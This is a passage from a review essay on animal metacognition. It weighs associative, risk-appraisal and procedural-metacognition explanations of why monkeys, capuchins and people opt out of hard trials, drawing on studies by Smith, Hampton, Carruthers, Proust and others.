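| 16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Dense |

This monkey opts out at levels 12 to 15, even though it has had no feedback on them, because little of what it learned at the extremes carries over to these middle stimuli, not because they have been punished. As in the response-strength model, the strengths of the answers are compared with a constant opt-out value, but here those strengths come from learning.

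The example also suggests why opt-outs could follow a monkey's own boundary. If "dense" starts with a higher value or spreads further than "sparse", the two answers become equally attractive at a level below 13. The monkey will then make many errors near level 13, but because feedback is deferred, it won't learn from them to move its boundary. Its opt-outs will cluster where both answers are weak, which is no longer where it makes the most errors. We would therefore expect an animal that has learned mainly from easy trials to show much the same separation of opt-outs from rewards that Smith and colleagues considered strong evidence against association.

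First-order explanations can also account for a monkey's behavior after a change of task, because the monkey can learn the new answers from easy trials while the opt-out symbol keeps its old value.

### Two models that fit the same curve

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, answered Le Pelley and other modellers by asking what a good fit proves. They fitted an associative model to about 3,000 trials from a macaque called Murph, which judged boxes of 60 different densities as sparse or dense and could opt out. In the model, Murph opted out when the strengths of the "sparse" and "dense" responses both fell below a threshold. On average, the model's predictions differed from Murph's response rates by 1.9 percentage points.

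They then fitted what they called a metacognitive model, in which Murph monitored its uncertainty and set two confidence limits, answering when a box seemed clearly sparse or clearly dense and opting out when it seemed to lie between the limits. This model was off by 1.4 percentage points. Both models had two adjustable parameters.

The metacognitive model could also reproduce the associative model's predictions almost perfectly, with an average difference of 0.13 percentage points. If the tendency to answer "sparse" weakens steadily as boxes get denser, it falls below the opt-out threshold at one particular density, and the tendency to answer "dense" does the same as boxes get sparser. The associative model therefore has Murph opt out between two densities, where both tendencies are weak. The metacognitive model also has Murph opt out between two limits, so the two models can make nearly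 the same predictions.

Smith and colleagues accuse the modellers of a logical mistake. Even if associative learning would produce a certain curve, finding that curve doesn't show that the animal learned by association. In the same way, someone who always carries an umbrella in the rain may also carry one in strong sun, so the umbrella doesn't show that it is raining. They also complain that other researchers treat a good fit as decisive when the model is associative but ignore it when the model is metacognitive.

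This is a fair criticism of the claim that monkeys actually use reinforcement learning, which the subtitle of Le Pelley's paper ("Simple Reinforcement Learning Explains Uncertainty in Nonhuman Animals") seems to make. It doesn't affect Le Pelley's more modest claim that Couchman and colleagues were wrong to argue that their result excluded low-level associative learning. One associative model that produces the result is enough to show that.

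The equivalence also holds only for models of behaviour after learning has finished. The associative model that Smith and colleagues fitted has fixed strengths, whereas a learning model predicts how behaviour changes with training. In the example above, the monkey would opt out at levels 9 to 18 after five rewarded answers at each extreme, but only at levels 12 to 15 after twenty. More practice on easy trials should therefore make it opt out less, even though the hard trials are no easier to judge. An animal that opts out because it can't tell whether a box is sparse or dense has no such reason to change. An experimenter could test this by varying the amount of easy practice while still deferring feedback on hard trials.

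In 2013 Smith and colleagues gave macaques a second task to do at the same time as the sparse-dense task. The second task disrupted the monkeys' opt-outs far more than their "sparse" and "dense" answers. Smith's group argues that associative models can't explain this difference, because in those models all three responses are reactions to a stimulus.

The experiment suggests that opting out takes more working memory or attention than answering, but it doesn't show what the monkeys were attending to. Weighing the likely result of answering against the result of skipping could take effort even if a monkey is thinking only about food and timeouts. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the macaques were conscious of their doubt. They propose a middle position, in which an animal has a basic capacity to monitor uncertainty.

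### Opting out in a new task

An animal that has learned which stimuli to avoid should have to learn again when the stimuli change. Templer and Hampton reported in 2012 that rhesus monkeys passed several such tests in memory tasks. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) tested how far one learned opt-out response would transfer.

Brown began with 12 male rhesus monkeys. Each trial showed a target and three identical distracters in the corners of a touchscreen, and the monkey had to touch the target. In the first task, the target differed from the distracters in size. Once the monkeys had learned this task, they could decline a test for a smaller but guaranteed reward. Brown then offered the same opt-out in tasks where the target differed in brightness, arc length or angle of rotation. On the hardest trials, the distracters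 eventually became identical to the target, so the monkeys could only guess.

Two more experiments tested memory by showing a monkey an image and later having it pick that image out from others. In one experiment the monkey could opt out with the test images in view, and in the other it had to decide whether to opt out before they appeared. Brown reasoned that a monkey using a private cue such as uncertainty should be able to transfer the opt-out to all of these tasks immediately.

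In 2017, Brown, Templer and Hampton reported that transfer from perception to memory was mixed and differed between individual monkeys. Brown calls the results "provisional evidence" that monkeys may be able to use a private cue that works across tasks.

The transfers between perceptual tasks are less demanding than they look. In every task, an easy trial had one item that stood out from three identical ones, and a hard trial had four that looked much the same. A monkey could have learned to decline whenever nothing stood out, and this public cue would still work when the task changed from size to brightness.

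The monkeys had also practised each new discrimination before Brown offered them the opt-out, so they could have learned which displays seldom led to food. A monkey that has learned to opt out whenever it expects little food can do so on the first trial of a new task without monitoring anything about itself.

The difficulty of the memory tests depends on what the monkey remembers, so the monkey can't be using an item that stands out as its cue. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) tested a more complex kind of memory. Monkeys saw five images in a row and then had to choose which of two had appeared first, or avoid the test. They were less accurate when the two images had appeared close together in the series, and they avoided those tests more often.

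Both test images had been in the series, so a monkey couldn't choose between them just by recognising one as familiar. It needed some memory of their order, and an unclear memory could lead it to opt out. However, the opt-out appeared at the same time as the test, so response competition remains a possible explanation.

### A test of seven hypotheses

In 2015 Benjamin Basile, Hampton and three colleagues tried to settle the matter for one kind of behaviour, which is looking for information. Earlier experiments had shown that monkeys look into tubes for hidden food more often when they haven't seen where it went. Basile and colleagues turned this into a computer task in which a monkey could take a memory test at once or see the answer again first. They compared seven explanations. As Smith and colleagues report, they found no support for six of them:

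- The monkey had learned to look again when it noticed itself hesitating.
- It had learned by rote which response to make in which situation.
- It looked again because something it expected had not happened.
- It looked again by default because no answer attracted it (response competition).
- It had a general habit of searching until it found what it wanted.
- It kept track of the answer with its body and looked again when it had lost the position.

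Hampton describes early experiments in which animals had to remember which of several doors led to food. Some solved the task by keeping their bodies pointed at the right door throughout the delay.

Basile and colleagues found consistent support for the seventh hypothesis, that the monkeys monitored their memories. Testing so many alternatives in a single task is an advance because it answers the objection that a different cue might explain each experiment. But the six rejected hypotheses don't include the possibility that the monkey responds to how strongly it remembers the answer without representing this as a fact about its memory. Such a monkey would also look again when its memory was weak.

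### What the controls have in common

The table brings together the main controls, including two that earlier experiments had already used.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out earns nothing | The opt-out symbol attracts the animal because it brings food | Learned stimulus cues, hesitation, response competition |
| Deferred feedback | Timeouts on hard trials taught the animal to avoid those stimuli | Generalisation from easy trials, response competition |
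| New stimuli or a new task | The animal learned to avoid particular stimuli | Hesitation, cues that the tasks share |
| Choosing before the test appears | Hesitation at the test, response competition | Cues from earlier in the trial, such as the length of a delay |
| Betting after the answer | Response competition | Hesitation, speed of answering |

Researchers can combine controls so that one rules out explanations another leaves open. In Hampton's 2001 experiment, for instance, monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, and they also faced new delays and trials without a sample. Reaction times can help researchers check whether animals are using their own response speed as a cue. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that macaques' willingness to wait for a reward normally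 had no relation to how fast they had answered. Together, these results make it hard to believe that all monkeys opt out only because of public cues.

No combination in the table excludes a first-order estimate based on a private signal. Suppose a monkey uses how clear the box looks, or how strongly it remembers the picture, to estimate that an answer will probably bring food. It doesn't need a reward for opting out, or feedback on each hard trial if it has already learned that faint impressions tend to lead to failure. It can make such estimates in a new task, before a test or after an answer. The estimates depend on a signal inside the monkey, but they are about the food.

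*Knowing Ourselves Together* similarly holds that simple reinforcement learning may be enough to explain what animals do in these experiments, and that explicit metacognition is hard to distinguish from first-order computation by behaviour alone.

### The burden of proof

Comparative psychologists have often used Morgan's canon to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. The rule, which C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, forbids explaining an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could have produced it. Smith and colleagues remarked in 2009 that the canon had "seldom had a fatter target to shoot at" than animal metacognition. Hampton likewise thought the standard for crediting animals with private metacognition was high, and Beran (2019) still saw important empirical and theoretical obstacles.

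In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) argues that Morgan's canon can't be used to decide between explanations. Morgan justified the canon by assuming that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that Morgan's own account of how faculties evolve allows a species to have either one without the other.

Later defences of preferring the lower explanation appeal to evolution, arguing for example that complex abilities need large brains, which use a lot of energy. Heyes replies that such arguments sometimes favour the higher explanation, because a species is more likely to have an ability if it has a large brain or close relatives with that ability. The point about relatives applies to apes and, less strongly, to rhesus monkeys, since humans can monitor their own uncertainty.

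Simplicity doesn't justify the canon either. An explanation can be simple because it has few parts, requires little memory or treats similar behaviour alike, and these kinds of simplicity can conflict. Heyes also cites Sober's result that a model giving an animal metarepresentation, or beliefs about beliefs, can have fewer adjustable parameters than one giving it only beliefs about the world.

Heyes is just as critical of researchers who ignore associative learning. Her example is an experiment in which chimpanzees preferred tokens that brought food to a partner as well as to themselves. The food was banana wrapped in noisy paper, so they might have come to like the rustling because it usually came just before they ate. To test this, an experimenter could play the rustling from the partner's cage while the chimpanzee could see that the partner got nothing. The chimpanzees should then lose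 their preference if they care about the partner, but keep it if they like the noise. Heyes thinks researchers should always consider associative learning but never accept it by default, and that only experiments for which the explanations predict different results can decide between them.

Smith and colleagues argue that metacognition is the simpler explanation. People and monkeys have related brains and produce nearly identical curves in some of these tasks, so they think it would be odd to explain the curves differently for each species. Smith had already made this argument with Couchman and Beran in a 2012 paper on the standard of evidence for animal metacognition. Smith and colleagues add that defenders of associative explanations propose a new cue whenever an experiment rules out the old one, whereas a single uncertainty signal would explain the results in perception, memory, counting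 and foraging.

If the same process produces both the monkeys' curve and the people's, it might be a first-order process in people too, and they might add "I wasn't sure" when they describe what they did. The argument from a single signal does count against explanations that need a new cue for every task. But an estimate of whether answering will bring food is also a single signal that covers all of those tasks, and a monkey can use it without representing its own uncertainty.

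## The argument that uncertainty responses are appraisals of risk

Peter Carruthers has argued since 2003 that an animal can opt out because it expects answering to go badly, without thinking about its own mind. Smith's group had explained their results as either learned associations with stimulus cues or the animals' monitoring of their own uncertainty. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2003) called this a false dichotomy because the animals could be thinking about sounds, pictures and actions rather than about their own uncertainty.

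Carruthers's explanation is therefore cognitive, not associative. He agrees with Smith's criticism of associative explanations and believes that an obsession with them has held comparative psychology back. On his account, a monkey keeps its options in mind, foresees their outcomes and picks one. Evidence from deferred feedback and transfer to new tasks may count against simple association, but not against Carruthers's explanation.

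The details have changed over the years, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A process is metacognitive only if it represents the animal's own cognition.
2. An animal can opt out of the right trials by foreseeing what each action will probably lead to and reacting to that prospect. It doesn't have to represent its own cognition to do so.
3. People say that they opted out because they were unsure, but they may be interpreting their behaviour afterwards.
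4. So well-chosen opt-outs are no evidence that an animal represents its own mind.

### Whether metacognition must represent cognition

Many comparative psychologists reject the definition in step 1, and Proust holds that animal experiments have already demonstrated a nonverbal kind of metacognition. A feeling of uncertainty regulates thinking by prompting a search for more information or a "don't know" response. *Foundations of Metacognition*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, separates the question of whether this feeling represents a mental state from the question of whether it matters if it doesn't.

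The argument doesn't really depend on the definition of metacognition. Carruthers once proposed that Smith's group drop the word "metacognition" and distinguish executive processes, which direct attention and manage working memory, from metarepresentational ones. Calling executive processes metacognitive would still leave open whether the monkeys represent their uncertainty.

### Plans that are too close to call

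In a 2008 paper, Carruthers tried to explain opt-outs using beliefs and desires that vary in strength. Suppose a monkey wants food and sees a box of middling density. It weakly believes that the box is sparse and about as weakly that it is dense, so its plans to press "sparse" and "dense" are about equally strong. This alone would not make it opt out, because it could follow the slightly stronger plan. Carruthers therefore added a mechanism, which his critics call a gatekeeper. When two plans are too close in strength, the gatekeeper stops the animal from acting on the stronger one and makes it gather information instead.

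In *Metacognition is prior*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) object that the gatekeeper is itself a second-order process. It takes the output of first-order thinking, assesses whether that output can produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy if not. They think this is the ability researchers have always called metacognition.

Carruthers can reply, as he does elsewhere, that a process can be above another without being about it. His description requires the gatekeeper to register only how close two plans are in strength, whereas Couchman and colleagues say it assesses the plans' chances of success. Suppose a monkey can press either of two buttons that each always deliver a grape. The two plans are equally strong, but neither can fail. A mechanism that registers only closeness would make the monkey hold back, while one that assesses the chance of success would let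 it press either button. If monkeys take the grape, as one would expect, closeness alone can't make them opt out.

The objection also has some force against the simpler mechanism. The closeness of two plans is a fact about the animal's plans, not about the box. On some theories of representation, a mechanism represents that fact if its job is to track it and act on it. But by that standard, the brain would represent nearly everything it regulates. Perner and Dienes worried about this when they discussed reaching for an object. Opt-out experiments can't show which theory of representation is right.

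### Feelings about the options

Carruthers and Ritchie proposed a version in 2012 that can do without a gatekeeper. As Carruthers and later Carruthers and Williams describe it, a monkey facing a hard box goes through these steps:

1. It rehearses an action in working memory, for example by imagining that it presses "dense".
2. It appraises the imagined action, using what it knows about the task. Since the box is hard to judge, pressing "dense" seems unlikely to bring food and likely to bring a boring timeout.
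3. The appraisal makes the action feel bad. The same happens when the monkey imagines pressing "sparse".
4. Opting out leads straight to the next trial, so it feels neutral or mildly good.
5. The monkey does what feels best.

On the risk-appraisal account, the monkey really is uncertain, but its uncertainty is something like anxiety about the two buttons. Carruthers and his colleagues took the idea from research on human decisions, in which people often choose by imagining an outcome and reacting to it emotionally. The account resembles expected-payoff models, except that the animal imagines an outcome and has a feeling about it.

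The risk-appraisal account explains the grapes case better than the gatekeeper account does, because the monkey feels good about both buttons and has no reason to hold back. Carruthers adds that it would explain why a second task disrupted macaques' opt-outs, since rehearsing actions uses working memory. The second task had little effect on "sparse" and "dense" answers, and he could say this is because a box that is easy to classify needs little rehearsal.

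Carruthers and Williams apply the same reasoning to memory, arguing that a monkey that has forgotten the sample should find declining the test more attractive than taking it. They don't count this as even a simple form of metamemory, because acting differently with and without a memory is just what it is to have or lack one.

Carruthers and Williams also discuss a 2015 experiment in which Beran and colleagues gave chimpanzees a memory test on a computer. The reward for a correct answer was available only briefly, at a hopper the chimpanzee had to move to. The chimpanzees went to the hopper when they had answered correctly and did not when they were wrong. Beran's team took this to show that the chimpanzees were aware of their confidence. Carruthers and Williams think a chimpanzee needed only to judge "that one was on the screen" about the picture it had just touched.

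*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* suggests a slightly different explanation for bets that follow an answer. An easy answer produces a good feeling, and good feelings make people readier to take risks. The animal could then bet high without noticing that the answer had been easy.

The account leaves unclear how an animal detects that an action will probably fail. In Hampton's memory test, the monkeys must have relied on something private, such as how complete the memory was. A monkey with no image of the sample has nothing to look for on the test screen, and here the first-order explanation is convincing. But a monkey that has a faint image, and has learned that faint images lead to failure, is using a property of its memory as a warning. Carruthers and Williams would say that the warning is still about the test. They may be right, but calling the process risk appraisal doesn't show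 that they are.

### Why people say they were unsure

Smith's group counts people's reports of uncertainty as support for a metacognitive reading of the monkeys' similar choices. Carruthers and Williams consider these reports weak evidence, because people constantly work out what others think and want, an ability psychologists call mindreading, and can apply this ability to themselves. When asked why they skipped a trial, they can correctly conclude that they were uncertain even if they weren't aware of their uncertainty when they skipped.

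Even if they were aware of it, the awareness may not have affected what they did. Carruthers and Williams cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work, which found that people are poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action. Carruthers also suggests why awareness might accompany the choice without causing it. Whatever is in working memory becomes available to many systems in the brain, including the one that interprets minds. A person holding a picture in memory will therefore usually recognise it as a memory, even if it would have influenced the choice without being recognised.

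This shows only that the reports could be interpretations. In some cases they probably aren't. The people who took a version of Baker's list-memory test were told to decline when they couldn't remember, so presumably at least some of them checked whether they remembered. People can thus produce Baker's pattern of declines by attending to their own memory. But if they can also produce it by appraising risk, we can't tell from the pattern which of the two Baker was doing, and that is enough for the argument.

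### Whether mindreading came first

If risk appraisal and self-monitoring predict the same opt-outs, the opt-outs support neither explanation over the other. Carruthers and Williams make the stronger claim that risk appraisal is the better explanation, and they argue for it on evolutionary grounds.

They point out that people are only weakly accurate judges of their own thinking. The ability develops late in childhood, varies between cultures and seems to depend on instruction. Mindreading, by contrast, appears in infancy and seems to be universal. They argue that if monkeys could already monitor their own minds, humans should be much better at it, because our ancestors depended so heavily on learning and negotiation that selection would have improved the ability. They conclude that metacognition is mindreading that people apply to themselves.

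One could object that exact arithmetic also develops slowly and depends on teaching, even though many animals have a rough sense of number. Carruthers and Williams answer that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection has had little time to act on it, whereas humans have always had to learn from one another.

This argument applies mainly to explicit judgements, such as saying how confident one is. People may well be good at acting on their uncertainty even if they are bad at putting it into words, and only the ability to act on it would have to be evolutionarily old.

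Couchman and colleagues argue the opposite, that metacognition evolved before mindreading. An animal whose habits don't tell it what to do would benefit greatly from noticing this and working out another course, so metacognition had a reason to evolve by itself. They also ask how the first mindreading animal could have thought that another animal wanted something if it had no idea of its own wanting. They add that no known species has mindreading without metacognition, but this assumes what is in dispute, because opt-outs are much of the evidence that other species have metacognition.

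### Capuchins and the cost of guessing

Researchers have tested the risk account in animals mainly with capuchins. In the sparse-dense task, most capuchins hardly ever opted out, even when an error meant a 90-second wait. Memory tests gave mixed results. Subias and colleagues describe a study by Fujita in which two capuchins opted out more often after longer delays but still accepted many trials they were likely to fail. Only one was more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. In another study, capuchins chose the task they were better at, but their accuracy was not significantly higher than when they had no choice.

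Couchman and colleagues thought the capuchins' failure counted against every first-order explanation, but Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might be less sensitive to risk than macaques. A capuchin that guesses between two answers still gets food half the time, but if there were six answers it would get food only about 17% of the time, so even a risk-tolerant animal might begin to opt out.

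Beran's group ran this kind of experiment. In *What are my chances*, monkeys had to find the largest of six stimuli and could opt out of any trial. All the rhesus monkeys, including some that had never used an opt-out before, selectively avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins opted out at least sometimes, but less often than the rhesus monkeys. In 2016 Beran and three colleagues compared riskier and safer versions of the task. Carruthers and Williams report that the capuchins began to opt out adaptively when they had six items to choose among.

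This is a success for the risk account because the suggestion came before the results. It also counters the claim that capuchins lack what they need to opt out. The earlier failure with 90-second timeouts shows what kind of risk matters to them. Suppose a monkey needs 3 seconds per trial, gets all the easy trials right and guesses on an equal number of hard ones.

| Task | Rewards per minute if it answers everything | Rewards per minute if it skips the hard trials |
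|---|---|---|
| Two options, 20-second timeout | 5.6 | 10 |
| Six options, 20-second timeout | 3.1 | 10 |
| Two options, 90-second timeout | 1.8 | 10 |

In this example, the long timeout penalizes guessing more than the four extra options do. If capuchins had cared mainly about lost time, they should have opted out when the timeout was long. They seem to respond more to a low chance of food on the current trial.

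But the result doesn't show that their opt-outs were first-order. A capuchin that monitored its own confidence might opt out only when it thought its chance of being right was below 40%. It would never opt out with two options, because its chance never falls below 50%, but it often would with six. The experiments support the view that capuchins tolerate more risk, but they don't show what capuchins use to judge that risk.

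Carruthers and Ritchie's reason for expecting the species to differ also looks doubtful. They pointed partly to diet, contrasting leaf and fruit eaters with generalists. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk*, published in 2026, groups rhesus macaques and capuchins together as species that use variable food sources and have often taken risks in experiments. More recent work has found that both can seek or avoid risk depending on the task, so a capuchin's tolerance for guessing may be specific to tests like these.

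### Searching out of curiosity

Carruthers and Williams give a parallel explanation of why apes and macaques look for hidden food when they haven't seen where it went. They think the animal is in a curiosity-like state whose content is a question about the world, such as "where the food is", whereas researchers have often described it as wanting knowledge it knows it lacks. Failing to find the answer in memory triggers this state, and finding the food ends it, but the animal doesn't have to represent its failure or its lack of knowledge. They note that pigeons and monkeys will give up part of a reward to learn sooner whether it is coming, and that infants look longer at events that surprise them, though few people credit pigeons or young infants with metacognition. Capuchins and pigeons nevertheless fail some tests in which they should look before choosing. Carruthers and Williams attribute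 this to differences in style, since capuchins tend to try everything quickly while macaques are more cautious. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a species can then have the right kind of curiosity and still not search. They do propose a better test in people, which is whether a second task that requires metacognition disrupts searching more than an equally hard task that doesn't. Their theory predicts that it should not.

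### Opting out and reporting confidence in people

Carruthers had also predicted that autistic people, who tend to find mindreading difficult, should opt out as well as anyone but judge their own confidence less accurately. On his account, opting out requires only risk appraisal, while people judge their own confidence by turning mindreading on themselves.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, tested this with 21 autistic adults and 22 neurotypical (non-autistic) adults of similar age and IQ. Carruthers was one of the researchers. Each person did 60 trials of two tasks:

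- In the opt-out task, they had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. A right answer won 10 pence and a wrong one lost 10 pence. Clicking a red arrow skipped the trial and left their money unchanged.
- In the confidence task, they had to answer every trial and then reply to the question "Are you confident?" If they said yes, they won or lost 10 pence depending on their answer. If they said no, they won and lost nothing.

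The researchers scored opt-outs by how much harder the skipped trials were than the ones people took. They scored confidence with a statistic called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc),

where a and b are the numbers of confident answers that were right and wrong, and c and d are the numbers of unconfident answers that were right and wrong. Someone with 36 confident right answers, 10 confident wrong ones, 6 unconfident right ones and 8 unconfident wrong ones would score 0.66. A score of 0 means that confidence had no relation to accuracy.

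In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they took, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. The autistic adults' confidence matched their accuracy less well than the other group's, a moderate to large difference (d = 0.67, or two thirds of a standard deviation). The correlation between scores on the two tasks was 0.12, which was not significant. Mindreading scores explained about 14% of the variation in gamma and less than 1% of the variation in the opt-out scores.

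Nicholson and colleagues conclude that opting out doesn't necessarily require metarepresentation. They add that they haven't shown that macaques lack metacognition, or even that macaques don't use it in these tasks. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which involves mindreading. They see little reason to believe this, and point out that it would mean giving up the idea that monkeys' opt-outs are a first step towards human self-awareness.

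The results agree with Carruthers's prediction, but the low correlation of 0.12 is less informative than it seems. With 43 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.41. The correlation of 0.38 between mindreading and gamma, on which the researchers rely, does not differ significantly from the correlation of 0.09 between mindreading and opting out (p ≈ 0.15, calculated here from the published figures).

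The opt-out score was probably also unreliable. The autistic adults skipped only 6% of the trials and the others 13%, or about four and eight trials out of 60. The payoffs gave them no reason to skip more. If someone has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 pence,

and skipping earns nothing. Since a guess between two options is right half the time, answering is never worse on average than skipping. A person who judged the risks perfectly and cared only about the money could have answered every trial, but the researchers gave anyone who never opted out a score of zero. Macaques have a better reason to opt out, because errors cost them time they could spend earning food.

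The payoffs raise another puzzle, because answering "no" to the confidence question had the same effect on people's money as skipping a trial. An autistic participant with a normal ability to appraise risk could therefore have used that ability to choose between "yes" and "no". Carruthers could say that the word "confident" leads people to examine their own minds instead. If so, people use different processes for nearly the same gamble, depending on how it is described.

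### Betting instead of opting out

The same team tested this more directly in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. People compared two patches, then either bet by clicking a triangle or a circle, or answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" The two versions differed only in their labels, with the triangle and "yes" winning or losing 30 points and the circle and "no" winning or losing 10.

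One experiment compared 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical children and adolescents. In another, 160 adults were divided into two groups, one that placed bets and one that reported confidence. Half of each group also listened to short phrases and chose the word that best described the speaker's state of mind. The researchers expected this listening task to compete with judgements of confidence for the resources people use in mindreading.

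They measured performance with the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ (how well a person's bets or reports separate right answers from wrong ones) by d′ (how well that person can tell the patches apart). A ratio of 1 means that the bets or reports are as good as the person's perception allows.

| Group | M-ratio for bets | M-ratio for confidence reports |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 1.04 | 0.51 |
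| Neurotypical children and adolescents | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Adults doing one task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Adults also judging speakers' states of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 |

The autistic group again did worse only when reporting confidence, and the mindreading task significantly impaired adults' reports but not their bets. Among the children and adolescents, the correlation between the two M-ratios was almost zero. The replication is useful because it used a different task and a new group of autistic participants.

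Another 62 adults reported their confidence while judging only whether each speaker was male or female, as a check on whether any second task would have harmed the reports. Half heard the original phrases, and half heard the words in reverse order in a neutral voice. The M-ratio was not significantly lower in either group than in adults who did only one task.

This control is less convincing when the groups are compared on meta-d′ itself. Meta-d′ averaged 1.76 for adults who only reported their confidence, 1.13 for those who also judged states of mind, 1.14 for those who judged the speaker's sex from the original phrases, and 1.43 for those who heard the phrases reversed. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they told the patches apart, so that can't easily explain why the M-ratios show such a different pattern. The ratio of 0.02 is also odd, because dividing the group's average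 meta-d′ by its average d′ would give about 0.9. A few people with extreme ratios must have pulled the average down. Doing two things at once does seem to make confidence reports less accurate, but the evidence that mindreading in particular does so is weaker than the M-ratios suggest. The original phrases may have led people to think about the speakers' feelings even when they didn't have to, as the researchers feared.

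The bets had the same problem as the red arrow. The triangle earned more on average whenever a person was more than 50% likely to be right, so people had little reason to choose the circle unless they had noticed a mistake. In Kornell's token task, by contrast, a monkey earned more on average by choosing the safe icon whenever its chance of being right was below two thirds.

In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025) compared betting with reporting in 204 Japanese adults. Everyone heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, had to judge whether a second sequence matched it. Before hearing the second sequence, 100 people reported whether they remembered the first, and 104 bet on their coming answer. A high bet won two points if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, while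 a low bet won one point or nothing. The groups were equally accurate, but the bets had a higher M-ratio than the reports.

Like the Nicholson team's results, these show that how people express their confidence affects how well it tracks their accuracy. But Nagamura and colleagues regard both bets and reports as metacognition, and one of their findings raises a problem for the view that bets bypass metacognition. After answering, everyone rated their confidence on the same five-point scale, and the people who had bet earlier in the trial gave more accurate ratings. If betting uses only an appraisal of risk, it isn't obvious why it should improve explicit judgements of confidence. Betting may have made people pay closer attention to how well they remembered the tones.

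## Monitoring without representing one's own mind

Some researchers think that a monkey that opts out is doing more than appraising a risk but need not be thinking about its own mind. Couchman and colleagues suggest that opt-outs could reflect cognitive monitoring that need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness. Joëlle Proust, who has developed a detailed position of this kind, holds that animals monitor their own thinking through feelings, such as uncertainty, and can use these feelings without any concept of a mental state.

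### Feelings about one's own thinking

When people can't recall a name, they sometimes feel sure that they know it and that it will come to them. Philosophers call this an epistemic feeling. Only one particular name would relieve the feeling, and Arango-Muñoz (2014) asks how it can point to that name when the person is not aware of it.

In a blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust compares three explanations of how people can tell that they know a name before they recall it. They might look directly at the memory and see that the name is there. They might infer that they know it, using the same abilities they use to work out what others know. Or the search itself might give them clues about whether it will succeed. Proust favours the last explanation and points out that people can have a strong feeling of knowing even when the fragments they have recalled are wrong. That is a problem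 for the first explanation, although the inference in the second could go wrong in the same way.

The clues include how soon an answer starts to form, how long the search takes and how many rival answers come to mind. Fluency here means the ease of any mental activity, not just perceiving a stimulus. Suppose a monkey usually recalls a picture quickly before choosing correctly and slowly before choosing wrongly. It could come to feel uneasy whenever recall is slow, so the same picture might make it confident on one trial and uneasy on another. Proust calls this internal reinforcement, because the monkey learns from feedback from its own activity. Following the psychologist Asher Koriat, she holds that the clues are unconscious but produce a conscious feeling, which influences the decision.

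This kind of monitoring is procedural metacognition. Declarative metacognition, which Proust also calls conceptual or analytic, uses concepts such as knowing and remembering, as when someone thinks "I am bad at remembering names".

### What makes it "meta"

Carruthers shares Perner and Dienes's worry that even simple movements involve monitoring and control. Proust replies that an activity counts only if it aims at information, as remembering does, and the animal as a whole can use the result. The pupil responds to the amount of light to protect the eye rather than to gain information. Similarly, a cat about to jump usually needs to know whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough to jump.

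Nagel (2014) gives a harder example in *The Meanings of Metacognition*. As it gets dark, people rely less on sight and more on touch and hearing, and they weight each sense almost exactly by how precise it currently is. This doesn't require a system that checks the senses, because a blurred image makes a wider spread of neurons respond, which automatically reduces its influence. Feelings of uncertainty play no part, and neither Nagel nor Proust counts the process as metacognition.

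Proust's restriction therefore excludes the cases that worried Carruthers. However, it classifies a process by its goal and by whether the animal can feel and use the result, and does not require the feeling to be about the animal's mind. A monkey trying to remember a picture might have a conscious feeling that the test will go badly. That feeling would meet Proust's definition even if it were about the test and not about the monkey's mind.

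Proust thinks Carruthers's account of curiosity is close to her own. The main difference is that he believes feelings like curiosity can trigger mental actions, such as paying attention, but don't monitor how well the thinking is going. She asks how a curious animal then detects a gap in its information, and whether it registers only that an answer is missing or also how uncertain it is. Carruthers could reply that beliefs about the world already vary in strength. An animal can weakly believe that the food is on the left without needing a separate process to measure that weakness.

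Proust also cites a 2014 experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues. Monkeys collected tokens on a screen by judging boxes as sparse or dense, and they lost all their tokens if they answered wrong. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but they then had to wait through a timeout and still judge the same box. They often cashed in when the box was hard to judge. Proust concludes that they combined their own uncertainty with the size of the possible loss.

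The monkeys probably combined an estimate of their chances with the stakes. A monkey with four tokens and a 50% chance of being right can expect to lose two tokens on average if it doesn't cash in, compared with 0.2 if its chance is 95%. This is good evidence that monkeys don't just avoid hard boxes, since cashing in didn't remove the box. But Carruthers's risk account also predicts it, so it doesn't show that the monkeys monitored their own thinking.

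### Young children

If procedural and declarative metacognition are separate, young children should be able to act on their uncertainty before they can report it. Proust reviews several experiments that tested this.

In 2008 Balcomb and Gerken taught three-year-olds pairs of items and let them skip questions in a memory test. The children later had to answer the skipped questions too, and did worse on these than on the ones they had chosen to answer. This design avoids a problem with the jay experiment, where nobody could tell how a bird would have done on the trials it declined.

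Paulus and colleagues (2013) asked children aged about three and a half to rate their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. The ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but after right answers the children looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence. The longer looks may have reflected confidence in their memory, but a child who is pleased to have found the right picture might also look longer at a happy face.

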